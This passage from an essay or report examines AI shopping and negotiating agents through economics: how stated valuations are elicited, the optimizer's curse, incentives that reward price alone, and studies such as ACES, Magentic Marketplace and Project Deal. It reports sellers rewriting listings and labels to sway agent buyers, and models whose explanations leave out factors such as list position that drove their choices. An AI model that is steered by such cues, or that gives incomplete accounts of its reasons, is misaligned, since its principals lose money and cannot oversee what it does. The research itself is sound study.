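The criterion leaves many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that it is "not universally discerning", and that conflicts between choices could make choice almost useless as a guide if every conceivable situation counted. They therefore allow analysts to exclude some choices, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated. Excluding a choice is easy to justify when the person got a fact wrong, but harder when their choices conflict over time. Some would trust the decision made a week ahead because it is calmer, while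 others would trust the one made on the day because only then does the person fully appreciate the reward. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the choices alone can't settle which decision to trust.

The objection is weaker for a shopping agent than it seems. Buyers' and choosers' valuations in the mug experiment differed by only 25 cents, so the range of values for a new purchase may often be narrow. A wide range is awkward for reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every outcome, but an agent in use could buy when the price is below the range, decline when it is above, and ask its principal when it is within the range. That seems better than using a midpoint the principal has never endorsed.

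### Asking for a number

People may have good reason not to give an agent their true limit. The untrained buyer in the negotiation study by Liu and colleagues soon offered its whole budget, so a principal who expected this would benefit from naming a lower limit. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak described a procedure that removes the incentive to understate. The buyer names a maximum b, and the experimenter then draws a price p at random. If p is no higher than b, the buyer gets the good and pays p. Otherwise there is no sale.

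Suppose the good is worth v to the buyer. Naming more than v changes the result only if the price falls between v and b, in which case the buyer pays more than the good is worth. Naming less than v changes the result only if the price falls between b and v, in which case the buyer misses a worthwhile purchase. The buyer therefore can't do better than to name v. If the price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10, the average gain is

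(vb − b²/2) / 10

which is highest at b = v. For a good worth $6, an honest answer gains $1.80 on average and an answer of $4 gains $1.60. Being wrong by $2 costs only 20 cents, so the procedure gives people no reason to lie but also little reason to think hard.

Setting the price at random can't correct a valuation that depends on the situation. When Kahneman and colleagues ran the mug experiment that way, the median owner still wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25.

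People have no money at stake when they answer hypothetical questions. Kahneman and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Brookshire and Coursey in which the average selling price in a survey was 77 times the average buying price. The ratio was much lower, though still large, in auctions that could lead to real payments: 6.1 in the first and 5.6 in the last. Hypothetical answers can be accurate when the value is obvious. In two markets for tokens with imaginary payoffs, students agreed to 29 of the 31 trades that theory predicted. An agent's setup questionnaire is more like the survey, because it asks people to work out on the spot what they would pay for things they may never have bought.

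### What an agent infers

An agent can't ask its user about every feature of every product, so it infers the rest from an interview, a purchase history or a persona (a short description of the user). Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, tested how well a language model could stand in for particular people. Forty participants each used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, for two hypothetical shopping tasks. The researchers then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeat the tasks using a persona of each participant, which included their income, shopping habits, personality and daily routine.

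The model chose the same product as the person it represented in 1.3% of cases. It agreed much more often on whether to buy at all, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect), but this is weak evidence because nearly every session ended with something in the cart. The low match rate also overstates the error, because Amazon sells many close substitutes. In one case, the participant chose a 4K monitor from LG and the model chose one from MSI. To measure the loss, researchers would need to know how much less the participant valued the MSI monitor. A persona can also omit what someone already owns, and in Anthropic's Project Deal an agent bought its principal a duplicate snowboard.

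Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, estimated how much money models treat a feature as being worth. They gave three models 240 choices between pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel and fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the answers. The implied willingness to pay for a feature is

−(effect of the feature on the choice) / (effect of one extra dollar of price)

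The models knew nothing about the user in these trials. The last column gives the values that an earlier study estimated for people.

| Feature, in HK$ per night | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
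| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models undervalued the view and overvalued club access and refunds. An agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro's valuations would pay HK$400 extra for a refundable booking that is worth HK$122 to a typical guest, a loss of HK$278. The human figures come from a 2015 study of one hotel, so they are a reference point and not the correct values for any particular traveller. Gemini was the closest to them on most features, and newer models may be closer.

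Sellers could easily exploit some of the errors. The prompt described the club at length, mentioning breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant. When the researchers cut that description, the value Llama placed on club access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. A hotel could therefore raise an agent's valuation of a feature by writing more about it.

Information about the user often made the estimates more extreme. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the models' values for club access rose by factors of 6.4 to 10. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, Gemini's value for club access reached HK$92,562, although no room in the test cost more than HK$3,200. Price barely affected its choices in this case, so the formula divided by a number close to zero. The estimate may reflect what the traveller wants,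 but the company would be very unlikely to agree to pay that much. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini chose the cheapest room every time, though even a poor student might pay HK$20 more for a booking they could cancel.

Models do better at predicting groups of customers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated customers with 9,300 human responses to 57 surveys on personal care products. Its method reached 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer the same survey twice. The surveys asked how likely people were to buy, which is easier to predict than how much they would pay. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between human and simulated answers on product pricing, but only 0.59 to 0.69 on questions about willingness to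 pay and to accept. On anchoring, where an irrelevant number sways people's answers, the correlation was 0.34 to 0.50 because the model largely ignored the number. This makes the model a poor simulation of a shopper, but it could be useful in an agent that acts for one.

Individual choices are harder to predict. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025), the best model predicted 77% of people's choices between heating options, which the study judged insufficient for practical use. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models' estimates of willingness to pay were often inaccurate or even had the wrong sign, as if people would pay to avoid a feature they like. Training on human choices within the same product category produced estimates with the right sign and roughly the right size. *Large Language Models for Market Research* (2024) mentions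 that GPT-4 was much more impatient than human participants. An agent with that bias would give too little weight to running costs such as ink or electricity.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent has no systematic bias at all. Several printers are on sale, each worth exactly $100 to the buyer, and the agent's estimate for each is equally likely to be $80 or $120, independently of the others. Every estimate is right on average. But the agent picks the highest, and with two printers at least one estimate is $120 three times out of four. The estimate it acts on therefore averages 0.75 × $120 + 0.25 × $80 = $110. With n printers the average is

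120 − 40 × (1/2)^n

which is $115 for three printers and $119.96 for ten, although the chosen printer is still worth $100.

If each printer costs $105, buying any of them leaves the buyer $5 worse off. The agent buys half the time when one printer is on sale and 999 times out of 1,000 when there are ten, recording a surplus of $15 with each purchase. More choice therefore makes the agent more likely to buy something that isn't worth its price to the buyer. This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, and it occurs even without a flattering listing like printer C's.

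An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value tends to overestimate that option. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it is general. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The agent's pick has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The agent must therefore overestimate its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the best option. If each estimate is unbiased, the overestimate for the best option averages zero, so the overestimate for the pick averages zero or more.

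The size of the bias depends on the number of options and the noise in the estimates. The table shows Smith and Winkler's results for equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. An added column applies these results to errors with a standard deviation of $20.

| Number of options | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of $20 |
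|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | $11 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $17 |
| 4 | 1.03 | $21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | $31 |

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that someone choosing among 30 options overestimates the value of the chosen one by about two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is $20, an agent that compares 30 listings would overvalue its choice by about $40.

The bias is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54 standard deviations for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, up from 0.22 in the original paper. In that case, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all the estimates share don't produce the curse. If an agent overrates every printer by $20, choosing among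 them adds no further bias, although the agent may still buy one when it should buy none. The winner's curse is a related effect in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the agent knew beforehand. When both the true values and the errors are normally distributed, this means moving the estimate toward the average for such products:

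corrected value = average + w × (estimate − average), where w = s² / (s² + σ²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true values across products and σ is the standard deviation of the error. Suppose printers are worth $100 on average and s is $10. An estimate of $130 with a σ of $20 becomes $106, while an estimate of $115 with a σ of $5 becomes $112. The agent should prefer the second printer because its estimate is more reliable and is higher after the correction. If every estimate is equally noisy, the correction doesn't change the ranking, but it can still stop the agent from buying when nothing on sale is worth the price.

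Ben-Haim points out that someone has to supply the probabilities the remedy requires. An agent could estimate them from its principal's past purchases, though there may be few. If it uses other people's purchases, the correction can pull its estimates for a poorer principal toward what richer people would pay.

### The charge of paternalism

An agent is open to the charge of paternalism when it knows what its principal thinks a thing is worth and acts on a different figure, but not when it corrects noise in its own estimates. Infante and colleagues criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them. They argue that this approach assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. The mug experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so an agent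 that "corrected" either figure could be imposing a preference that its designer had made up.

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some paternalism is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to display its food in some order, and the order affects what people eat. An agent likewise has to choose how to order options and word its questions. This is a good reason to choose both with the principal's interests in mind, but it doesn't justify disregarding the principal's answers.

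Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, proposes a narrower rule. He would question people's judgement only when they misunderstand how their options lead to outcomes. Infante and colleagues themselves accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, as when energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs and customers pick a more expensive one. Similarly, if a buyer thinks a printer's ink costs $10 when it costs $60, the agent should tell them the real price, then buy the printer if they still want it.

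The gadget bought on credit is a harder case, because the buyer may know exactly what the repayments will be. Under Bernheim's rule, the agent has no grounds to refuse. But the buyer might have told the agent a month earlier to wait a day before any purchase on credit. By following this instruction, the agent enforces the buyer's own judgement, even if the buyer is now impatient. If the buyer then cancels the instruction, the agent faces the conflict between earlier and later choices that Bernheim and Rangel leave open. A short delay is at least a mild response, since the buyer can still have the gadget tomorrow.

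An agent is easier to dismiss than a government, so its corrections to people's valuations are easier to accept, but only if people can see them. A principal who learns only that the agent bought nothing can't tell whether it found nothing suitable or decided that their valuation was too high. A supplier that earns a commission would also profit from permission to correct valuations, because the agent could raise them as well as lower them. An agent that shows the stated figure, the figure it used and its reason for the change gives its principal a chance to object before the money is spent.

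## Shopping agents and the qualities a price leaves out

A shopping agent can read a price exactly, but it has to estimate how long a product will last or how hard it would be to return. If its reward depends only on the price, better estimates don't increase that reward. Economists have already studied this problem in human employees, and their explanation applies to software with few changes.

### Several tasks and one reward

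In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for instance, gives them a reason to drill pupils for the test and neglect everything else. Holmström and Milgrom showed that strongly rewarding the measured part can leave the employer worse off than paying a fixed salary.

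In the simplest version of the model, an agent has a fixed amount of effort T and doesn't mind what it works on. It spends t₁ on a task the principal can measure and t₂ on one the principal can't:

principal's benefit = f(t₁) + g(t₂), where t₁ + t₂ = T

agent's reward = α f(t₁)

If α is zero, the agent gains nothing from either task and may as well divide its effort as the principal asks. Any α above zero leads it to put all its effort into the first task.

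A shopping agent can open only so many pages before it has to decide. Suppose the limit is 20. Using t pages to compare prices saves the buyer 10√t dollars, and using t pages to read reviews and warranties finds a product worth 10√t dollars more to the buyer. The buyer does best when the agent uses ten pages for each, for a total gain of about $63. An agent rewarded only for savings uses all 20 pages to compare prices, and the buyer gains only about $45.

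Language models also have habits from earlier training, which may give some weight to both tasks. If those habits put an equal weight h on each task and a price reward adds α to the first, the agent divides its pages in the ratio

t₁ / t₂ = ((h + α) / h)²

When α equals h, the agent spends 16 pages on prices and 4 on quality, and the buyer still gains $60. When α is three times h, the agent spends nearly 19 pages on prices and the gain falls to $54. A mild price reward therefore does little harm in this example. A crude measure of quality does little harm either, because an agent whose reward counts quality at half its proper weight, with no other habits, would also split its pages 16 to 4.

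### Durability, returns, time and privacy

A $30 kettle that lasts two years costs $15 a year, while a $45 kettle that lasts five years costs $9. An agent that minimises the price buys the first and appears to have saved $15. The price can also leave out return terms. A shop might take $3 off a $50 pair of shoes if the buyer gives up the right to return them. If one pair in five doesn't fit and the buyer can't resell it, the buyer saves $3 but loses an average of $9.40 on shoes that don't fit.

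An agent can also save money by using its principal's time. If it splits an order among three shops to save $4, and the extra deliveries take the principal half an hour, it has valued that time at $8 an hour. The principal may disagree with that value, but the agent's record includes only the $4 saved, not the half hour lost.

A developer with data on product lifetimes, return rates and the value of the principal's time could put all of these costs in dollars. Privacy is harder to value in dollars. If an agent accepts a $5 coupon in exchange for a phone number and consent to marketing, the harm comes later, if at all, and the principal may not know what avoiding it would be worth.

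Consumer surplus includes the value of these qualities, as it did for the three printers, but an agent that has to estimate them will tend to rely on whatever a listing displays clearly. Experiments show how much weight shopping agents give to this information.

### A mock shop with random prices

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues) describes ACES, a mock online shop for testing AI agents. The shop displays eight products in two rows of four, and its categories range from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent sees a screenshot and buys one product for a person who has stated no particular requirements. In the main experiments, nobody told the agents to save money or rewarded them for it, so the results show how models weigh price and other features by default.

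The simplest tests used eight products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating, so the right choice didn't depend on taste. Several models still often chose wrong, although a random choice would have been wrong 87.5% of the time.

| Share of trials in which the model missed the better product | 1% cheaper | 10% cheaper | Rating higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
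| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In some failures the model missed the price difference. In others it identified the lower price but dismissed it as a display error, or stated a preference for the "standard" price.

For the main experiments, the researchers used real product listings and shuffled their positions. They also changed each price, rating and number of reviews at random, and attached three kinds of label at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning of low stock. The randomness meant that a product's label or place on the page had nothing to do with how good it was. From nearly 4,000 choices per model, the researchers estimated a weight for each feature. As with the Hong Kong hotel rooms, dividing that weight by the weight on price turns it into money,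 here the percentage a seller could add to the price without losing sales:

price increase = exp(weight of the feature / size of the weight on log price) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, the weight was 1.060 on the "Overall Pick" label and −1.623 on log price, so the label offset a 92% price increase.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | +113% | +91% | +17% |
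| "Overall Pick" label | +92% | +65% | +138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | +35% | +67% | +28% |
| Twice as many reviews | +19% | +37% | +17% |
| "Sponsored" label | −8% | −14% | −11% |
| Low-stock label | −5% | −6% | −15% |

A seller could double a product's price and still sell as many to Claude Sonnet 4 if the product moved from the bottom row to the top. Premiums for ratings and "Overall Pick" are easier to defend, because ratings contain information about quality and in a real shop "Overall Pick" might too. But GPT-4.1 would have accepted a price two-thirds higher for a rating of 4.6 instead of 4.5, which seems far too much. The models also disagreed so widely that they can't all have been right about what a typical buyer would want.

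### An instruction to prioritise price

ACES also included something close to a test of the multitask model, in which the researchers told the agents to ignore position and prioritise price. The agents then put three to six times as much weight on price and 45% to 75% less on ratings. By the same formula, both changes reduce what the agents would pay for a rating 0.1 higher.

| Price increase accepted for a rating 0.1 higher | Default prompt | Told to prioritise price |
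|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34% | 2% |

The agents followed their instructions, and for someone who only needs staplers this may be an improvement. But ratings were one of the few signs of quality on the page, and a single sentence in the prompt made the agents nearly disregard them.

The instruction also helped by sharply reducing the premium for "Overall Pick". An agent that concentrates on price is harder for a platform to steer with a label. Position still had some influence, and telling the agents only to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.

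### Rewritten listings

Sellers can learn what agents respond to. In another ACES experiment, the researchers picked one product in each category and gave GPT-4.1 that product's features, a screenshot of the shop and the sales of all eight products. GPT-4.1 then rewrote the title without inventing features. Market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 did the buying, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

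The effects varied widely around these averages. In three-quarters of cases, the new title had no statistically significant effect, but some of the other gains were very large. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its seller's new title moved words such as "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The old title already included both words, so the agent learned nothing new about the pad. The same title gained about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

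Each seller had only one attempt, and no competitor responded. A seller who kept testing titles against a popular model would probably do better, at least until competitors did the same.

### The first offer received

An ACES agent sees all its options at once, but if businesses have agents too, offers arrive one at a time and the buyer's agent has to decide how long to wait. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such markets in *Magentic Marketplace*, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received proposals and paid for one.

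A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's utility from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is the value of having the whole request met, and F is 1 if the business met all of it and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a meal usually costs $11, V is $22, so a suitable restaurant that charges $10 gives a utility of $12. A restaurant that charges $8 but has no live music gives −$8. Consumer welfare was the sum of these utilities over all customers.

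Most of the commercial models achieved higher welfare than a rule that bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities. That rule resembles an agent with a price-only reward, so the result shows what an agent can gain by asking about more than price. When the search returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare.

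The agents were much worse at comparing offers. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal in 60% to 100% of cases. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. The preference for the first proposal was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, accepting the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

Even in that case, speed is worth a great deal to a business. A contractor who makes $40 per job would average $24 per request by replying first and about $5 by replying third. To average $24 when replying third, the contractor would need to make $180 per job. Cutting the price or doing better work doesn't help if the agent has already paid someone else when the proposal arrives. Prices then convey less of the knowledge Hayek valued in them, because a business that can do the job cheaply wins few customers by charging less.

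Accepting the first offer doesn't hurt the customer if the offers are equally good, so these percentages don't measure the harm. A related experiment suggests the harm can be large. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal, Hua and colleagues suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers arrived early.

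The monetary objective didn't cause this problem. The researchers had told the agents to meet every requirement at the lowest price, and agents that stopped at the first offer weren't following that instruction. Training on a monetary reward might even correct the habit. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on selling to several buyers, the seller trained on profit approached 2.4 buyers on average and delayed agreement until the buyer with the highest valuation had raised its offer. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning approached 3.8 buyers but sold to the one with the highest valuation less than half the time.

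Consumer welfare in these simulations is a sum of money calculated from assigned values. Two restaurants that both meet a request differ only in price under this measure, which excludes food quality and kitchen cleanliness. An agent could therefore maximize consumer welfare while sending every customer to the restaurant with the worst food.

### Results from later studies

Newer models make fewer mistakes on simple choices, but other parts of a listing still sway them. The ACES researchers have since tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. Besbes and colleagues report that position effects still differ between models, that platform endorsements still raise sales and that "Sponsored" labels still reduce them. (What sellers pay for placement is a separate matter.)

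How much a product's position in a list affects an agent's choice now seems to depend heavily on the model and its settings. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and found that position affected the final choice mainly when the model used little reasoning. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, tested twelve mostly older models on sets of five hotels with random features. First place on the list was worth about $12 a night on average, but roughly ten times that for one model.

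The hotel study also shows which qualities affect models' choices when several are visible. The best rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. An environmental certificate added 11.6 points, more than the evidence on human travellers suggests, while replies from management to guests' reviews made no difference. The models' explanations matched their behaviour only partly. List position and the number of reviews affected their choices but were missing from their explanations, so a principal who read the explanations wouldn't have learned of either effect.

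The wording of a product listing can affect a model's choice as much as a substantial discount. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed models two equally good products, added a sentence to one listing and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the sentences seemed equally effective at equal prices, where models chose the product with the added sentence at least 95% of the time, but the price increases needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

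Some of those sentences contained information, such as a large number of previous buyers, so a buyer might reasonably pay more because of them. But one of the largest premiums came from writing "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" on one product and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" on the other, which mean the same thing. An agent that calculated surplus correctly would pay nothing extra for the product with the first version.

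Reasoning only partly protects agents against defaults. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), agents chose a preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning, where 50% would have shown no bias. This matters for privacy and return terms because shops can preselect consent to marketing or an unwanted extra as easily as a product.

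The evidence for the first-proposal preference comes from models released by 2025, so the preference may be weaker in current models. That is plausible because reasoning weakens some of the other biases, but every model in the original test preferred the first proposal.

### Compared with human shoppers

People are inattentive shoppers too, so an agent with biases may still be an improvement. According to *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), people look more often at the centre of a display and the middle shelves, and what they look at predicts what they choose. A person in a hurry may miss a better kettle on the second page of results.

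Direct comparisons of AI agents and people have had mixed results. Wadi and Ma compared their agents with field data on human shoppers and found that the agents searched more widely. A low rank made both groups less likely to inspect a product, but it affected the agents less, and they tended instead to skip products in the middle of the list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports that people had a stronger position bias than AI agents when the order of the list was random.

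*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that its human participants were less sensitive to the features of a listing than every model tested. Order shifted their choices by 4 percentage points, a higher rating by 5, a lower price by 9.4 and persuasive messages by 9.9. Only the effect of the messages was statistically significant. Low sensitivity can be a drawback, since a shopper who barely responds to a lower price will miss bargains.

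These findings may be compatible. Reading another listing takes a person time and effort but takes an agent very little, so agents should do better when the hard part is searching a long list. When comparing the options it has found, an agent may give far too much weight to a badge or phrase that a person would hardly notice. If so, agents help most with standard goods from many sellers, and least with products whose important qualities are hard to judge from a listing.

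Letting the agent decide alone can also remove a source of human error. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that even when an assistant ranks the best product first, the alternative displayed beside it can lead a person to choose a worse one. Full delegation removes that distortion, but its effect on welfare depends on how the market adjusts.

People who shop through the same model also share its mistakes, whereas the mistakes of people who shop for themselves vary. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) review early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, and ask whether shared agents would disadvantage people with unusual preferences. Uniform demand can also shift all at once. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, a Fitbit watch in the ACES shop lost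 25 percentage points of market share, although the watches, their prices and their ratings had not changed.

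## Negotiating agents and the division of the gains

The agents in most of the shopping experiments could only accept or reject a listed price. An agent that haggles also influences the price, so a monetary objective rewards it partly for taking money from the other side.

### The bargaining range

Suppose someone would sell a desk for anything above $40 and someone else would pay up to $100 for it. Any price between these two reservation prices leaves both better off than no sale, and economists call the interval the bargaining range. If the seller's reservation price is s, the buyer's is b and the price is P, then

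buyer's gain + seller's gain = (b − P) + (P − s) = b − s

Selling the desk creates a gain of $60 whether the price is $50 or $90, and the price only divides that gain between the buyer and the seller. A buyer's agent that talks the seller down from $90 to $50 makes its principal $40 better off and the seller $40 worse off.

The buyer has good reason to want that $40. But a reward for a low price ignores anything that increases the total gain, including the other terms of the deal. Suppose delivering the desk would cost the seller $10 and be worth $25 to the buyer. If the seller charges $15 for delivery, the buyer gains another $10 and the seller another $5. An agent scored on the total price would refuse delivery because it adds $15 to that price.

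The total gain also depends on whether there is a deal, and a poorly chosen score can lead an agent to miss deals that would produce a gain or make deals that produce a loss. Suppose the buyer's agent can make only one offer and doesn't know the seller's reservation price, which is equally likely to be $20, $50, $80, $110 or $140. The desk is still worth $100 to the buyer.

| What the agent is scored on | Its offer | Chance of a deal | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
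|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of the desks it buys | $20 | 1 in 5 | $16 | $0 |
| Buyer's surplus, with zero for no deal | $50 | 2 in 5 | $20 | $6 |
| Number of deals | $140 | 5 in 5 | −$40 | $60 |

The desk is worth $100 to the buyer, and three of the five possible sellers would accept less, so both sides would want a deal in those three cases. The agent scored on price closes only one of these deals, though its record looks excellent because every desk it buys costs $20. The agent scored on deals pays $140 for the desk, so the buyer would be better off without an agent.

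Surplus is the best score for the buyer, but a buyer scored on it still loses the deal with the $80 seller, because offering $80 would mean paying the two cheaper sellers $30 more. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this problem is general. When neither side knows the other's limit and it is uncertain who values the good more, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

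The reward that Liu and colleagues gave their negotiating buyer was a form of surplus, so it discouraged both bad deals and needless refusals. But agents trained this way could still make each other worse off. Suppose the desk offers a $60 gain to divide. A tough agent insists on $40, while a moderate one accepts $20 from a tough agent and splits the gain evenly with another moderate one. Two tough agents never agree. Against a moderate opponent, a tough agent earns $40 and a moderate one earns $30, so training favours toughness. The advantage disappears once a third of all agents are tough, but by then one worthwhile deal in nine fails, and the average gain per agent has fallen from $30 to about $27.

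### Project Deal

Most negotiation experiments assign reservation prices, so they can't show what the gains are worth to anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents spent a week trading the real belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Anthropic wrote the answers into a prompt for that person's agent and gave each person a $100 budget. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

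Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person was equally likely to get Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its participants handed over the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000.

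Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable given a median price of $12 and a mean of about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid the same seller $38 for a broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

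In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Unlike better prices, which only move money between buyer and seller, extra deals can increase the total gains from trade. But Haiku agents may otherwise have made some of these deals, in which case Opus increased its principals' share of trade more than it increased total trade.

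The participants hardly noticed any of this. Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets without saying which models had represented them. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning the deal favoured neither side. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

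### An unnoticed loss or an unimportant one

Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents got worse deals and didn't seem to notice, and warns that the same could happen in real markets. This is plausible, especially because people outside an experiment never see what a better agent would have got for them. The bicycle's owner, for example, could not have known that a better agent would have got $27 more.

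Another reading is that the money mattered little to the participants. The average person in the real market made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so the price differences add up to roughly $14 per person. The four markets also left people with different goods, and someone could reasonably prefer the market where they got the book they wanted, even if they paid $3 more for it. The fairness ratings fit this reading too, because both $38 and $65 could be fair prices for the bicycle if both lay within the bargaining range.

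For cheap second-hand goods, the second reading seems somewhat more likely, since participants could compare all four results and many still preferred Haiku's. But the ranking is weak evidence for either reading. A preference for Opus would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 participants had shared it, so the experiment could easily have missed a real preference. Anthropic could learn more by pointing out the price differences and asking people to rank the markets again. Those who had overlooked a loss would probably change their ranking, but those who didn't care about the money would not.

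Some of what people gained or lost doesn't appear in the prices. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly, but a score based on price would be the same whether or not he needed a second one. Another agent offered a free day with its principal's dog, and a colleague's agent accepted. The two people and the dog met as agreed, but the deal added nothing to the $4,000.

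Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested more directly how accurately agents captured people's preferences. Employees from six offices each brought a book to give away, and the company compared agents' choices with each person's ranking of ten books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the markets fell short mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented. For principals like these, improving the interview may help more than improving the agent's bargaining.

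### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others asked them to start with very low offers. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the advantage shrank to about $1. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be chance.

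The agents followed at least some of their instructions, since one negotiated in the voice of a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its principal's request. But the participants chose their own instructions, so people who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in ways that hid a small effect.

In Project Swap, Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. Tough bargaining had a slight advantage this time, according to 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their principals' lists so that everyone would get one. This left their principals somewhat worse off but helped the other participants, and an agent trained only on its own principal's gain would probably stop doing it.

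According to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, warmer agents got better outcomes in an international competition between AI negotiators. This finding is compatible with the one on toughness if toughness improves a negotiator's share of a deal while warmth makes a deal more likely.

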